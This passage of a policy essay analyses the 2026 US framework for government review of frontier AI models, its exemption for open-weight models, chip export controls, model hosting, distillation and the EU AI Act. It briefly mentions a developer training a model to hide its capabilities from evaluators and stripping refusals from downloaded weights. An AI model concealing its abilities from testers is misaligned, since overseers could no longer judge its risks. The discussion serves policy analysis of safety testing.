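The review process is less voluntary than the order's text suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told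 staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Developers aware of both episodes will probably hesitate to decline a review.

Both interventions worked because the models were closed. Anthropic could cut off foreign users because they could access the models only through its servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have had almost no effect.

### The briefing of 4 August

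Officials described the finished framework to executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 4 August. The officials did not publish it, so outsiders know only what people familiar with the meeting told reporters.

Those accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by US companies. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, described one for the models of their Chinese rivals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who say the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. If so, open-weight models from every country are exempt, which is consistent with both reports.

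The executive order doesn't require this exemption, because it never mentions open or closed weights. Its wording allows the NSA to designate an open-weight model, and officials could end the exemption without a new order. The day after the briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering doing so. On 12 August, Wired reported that the administration would bring frontier-level open models into the framework. By early December, there was no public evidence that it had done so, but because the framework is secret, officials could have made the change without announcing it.

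### Whether the exemption makes sense

Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exemption is that anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards, so a safety review would accomplish little. That possibility is a reason to test the models with their refusals removed rather than skip the test.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. However, the main difference favours reviewing open models more carefully, because nobody can withdraw them once their weights are published. The order's steps could also fit an open release quite well, with the developer giving access first to the government, then to trusted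 partners, and publishing the weights last.

A better argument for the exemption is that open models have usually trailed closed ones by several months, so if the NSA has already tested a stronger closed model, it knows roughly what open models will soon be able to do. But to prepare, defenders also need to know when the open model will arrive and how good it is at hacking. When Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights ten days after the briefing, no American review could have compelled the company to submit the model, and because of the exemption, officials had no established process for asking it to.

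The government can still test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission. The civilian office best suited to such work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A single worst-case test simulating an attacker as well funded as the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss would use at least a tenth of the center's annual allocation.

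### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The exemption followed a public argument among AI companies. Reports in July that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models led 25 companies and organisations to sign Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

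The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

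It also favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a sensible standard for most products, since a regulator can recall a faulty heater after the first fire. But if regulators wait for an open-weight model to cause harm, its weights will already be public and cannot be recalled.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

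Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and can strengthen competition, but he disputes whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it helps attackers more, because someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to produce. He would use testing to decide whether open models pose a greater risk. But tests cannot show how many people would misuse a model, so they would not fully resolve the disagreement.

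Both sides have commercial interests, but these don't fully explain their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet both signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-capitalised laboratory. The burden on small developers would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests.

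A ban on using open models would be much worse for small firms than a testing requirement. Harry Godfrey, who heads a group representing nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban an "existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview quoted by ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). But neither Anthropic nor the executive order proposed one.

### Criteria that only some companies have seen

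Another complaint is that the framework is secret. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) describes critics' concern that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The definition is unclear even to companies that attended. Ramkumar's sources said developers and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently. They expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. The hypothetical 40-person company with the hacking model has less information. Its model might be state of the art at breaking into networks but mediocre at everything else, and the company can't look up whether such a model counts as state of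 the art under the framework.

Secrecy also matters because a firm chosen as a trusted partner in the programme can use a leading model before its competitors can. If officials and large developers choose the partners in private, a small security firm may never learn that it could have applied.

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. National security is a sound reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that the benchmark may deserve classification but that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right, since the government could publish who is covered, how to apply, how long each step takes and how to appeal without revealing the test questions.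 Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for the framework.

Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run AI oversight publicly. The FRONTIER Act, her bill with Jay Obernolte, would put that oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Lau and colleagues report that her November rewrite would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. But the bill's original threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and Inkling used about a ninth of that, by the earlier rough estimate. A law with this threshold would give open-weight developers clearer rules than the secret framework does, but it would not cover many of them.

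Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has instead proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews, which would bring in expertise the government lacks. It could also let the largest companies write tests that suit their own models, unless small and open-weight developers had guaranteed seats.

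The administration also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The internal controls announced at the meeting are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. They may reduce accidents like the Hugging Face breach, but they do not affect people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

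### When the developer is abroad

Even a compulsory American review would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. A laboratory in Shanghai with no office, staff or bank account in the United States could develop a model that is better at hacking than any that people can already download, ignore an American request to test it, and post the weights on Hugging Face and a Chinese site.

The United States could fine the laboratory but would struggle to collect. It could also threaten to bar the laboratory from the American market, but that would matter less to a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns its money in China than to one that sells an API to American customers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this means persuading the Chinese government to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because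 preventing them is in China's interest too.

Without such an agreement, the United States can act only on things within its reach.

| Where the government acts | What it can achieve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes training large models slower and more expensive | Running a published model, which takes few chips |
| Cloud computing | Closes off rented chips for training | Private machines and providers in other countries |
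| Hosting sites | Removes the easiest way to download a model | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Commercial users | Reduces companies' dependence on foreign models | Criminals, who will ignore the rule |
| Government purchasing | Keeps a model out of official systems | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |

Of the controls in the table, only those on chips and cloud computing can affect a foreign developer before it publishes a model. The other three can limit who uses the model afterwards.

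### Chips and rented computing

Chip controls affect training most. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If those chips performed like H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they could supply 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the amount used to train Inkling, in 16 days. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take nearly five months. Halving the number of chips would double both times. The actual delay would be longer because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

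Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory for a model the size of Ergo. At $4 per chip-hour, they would cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. A criminal group could still rent 16 chips under an export control that makes 20,000 hard to get.

American policy on chip sales to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. That is about 44 times Moonshot's reported allocation. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

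Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. A week later, it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The list restricts exports to the companies named, but it does not stop Americans from downloading a model.

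Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. Lawmakers have circulated possible text from four chip bills, including a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A rule on remote access depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, but a developer can hide its identity by renting through a shell company. Location checks, which Nvidia now requires from some overseas providers, would help to find smuggled chips but would not reveal who is renting them.

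These measures could widen the gap between American models and Chinese open-weight ones, which would give defenders more time. They would do nothing about dangerous weights that an American or European developer chose to publish.

### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could require it to remove a model. But a 1.1-terabyte model takes about two and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so many people would already have copies if the order arrived the day after the model's release.

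Finding the copies would also be difficult. A host can block a file by its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash and evades the block. Popular models also have thousands of legitimate derivatives, and a host would have to decide which of them still had the dangerous ability. Removing a model that proves unexpectedly harmful is still worthwhile, because it makes casual misuse harder and lets honest users know they should stop using it. Removal works better if the host can also hold a new upload of a very capable model for a few days while someone tests it.

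### Companies that use Chinese models

American companies already rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models. In August, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by two House committees, which also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. At 30 times the price, a start-up that pays $5,000 a month would pay $150,000. Many would pay less than that by switching to an American open model. However, *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (Under30CEO, 2026) reports that the committees concluded that none yet matched the Chinese models on price and quality.

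The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Disclosure would cost little, but stating only that a model is Chinese would mainly embarrass the company. Naming the exact version and its hash would be more useful, because customers could then tell whether a newly discovered fault affected them.

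Restricting commercial use would not prevent attacks. Amodei argues this against a ban, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Restrictions could, however, reduce dependence on China, the committees' main concern. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks vague, because hidden faults are possible in any AI system.

A rule based on origin is also hard to apply to derivatives. Cursor, an American coding service, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Composer 2 counts as Chinese, so presumably do thousands of other fine-tuned models whose owners may not know what they were built on. Otherwise, a company can avoid the rule with a little fine-tuning.

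DoorDash has a more sensible approach. It told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, and treats everything the model produces as untrusted. These precautions work whichever country a model comes from, and a small firm can afford most of them.

### Government purchasing

Governments have the clearest authority over what they buy. Under30CEO reports that an order in October kept DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies, and that the committees want to bar every Chinese-developed model from federal IT systems and contract work. Neither measure would affect hospitals, banks or criminals that sell nothing to the government.

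The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, wants government purchasing to stay neutral between open and closed models. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), BSA asks agencies to judge a system by its performance, security and fitness for the job. In December, the group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower cost across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA also wants official guidance on checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. Small firms would benefit most from this guidance, since they are the least able to work out a procedure themselves.

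BSA also asks for responsibility to depend on how an organisation uses a model rather than on how the developer released it. This works for an insurer that deploys a downloaded model carelessly, because a court can hold the insurer responsible, but not for a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members. For the few open models that would give such a gang a new ability, the release is the last event that a regulator can influence.

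The House committees also proposed a national programme for American open-weight models, with pooled computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks building a domestic alternative is their best idea. It would give companies a reason to leave Chinese models without forcing them to. But criminals could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so the programme would need to run a worst-case test on each model before release.

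### Distillation as a reason for controls

American officials justify action against Chinese developers partly by accusing them of distilling American models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, he accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That month, Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of such theft. By November, officials had not taken punitive action, according to the same Reuters report.

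Distillation is hard to police because small amounts look like normal use. Suppose a training example contains 10,000 tokens of a model's output. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 1,000 examples would cost $400. A million examples would cost $400,000, but a campaign that split them evenly among 1,000 accounts would spend only $400 through each. To detect this, a developer would have to spot similarities between the accounts' questions, payments or network addresses.

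Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal. If so, stopping distillation would give defenders more time to prepare, as chip controls would. Sanctioning a developer after it has released a distilled model's weights can deter future distillation campaigns but can't make those weights private again.

The accusation is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A model trained entirely on lawful data can be just as good at hacking as a distilled one, and a distilled model built to sort invoices is not dangerous. Many small developers train on the outputs of models whose licences allow it. The signatories of the July letter asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies for theft instead of broad limits on distillation, and Amodei agrees with them on this.

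### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act gives officials powers over open-weight models that the American order doesn't. The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission can demand information and run its own evaluation. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

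The EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model is released, so Europe doesn't license models either. But developers must normally notify the Commission of a model that meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold before they finish training it, so officials should learn about a large open-weight model while its weights are still private. That gives them time to ask for worst-case test results, which the American framework, as described in August, does not provide for open models.

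Once a model's weights are published, no one, including the European Commission, can recall the copies. The Commission's fines will deter Mistral or Amazon, which have large businesses in Europe, far more than a foreign laboratory with no European customers. The Commission could therefore enforce the law strictly against a French developer, and a Chinese developer could still release an equally capable model the following month.
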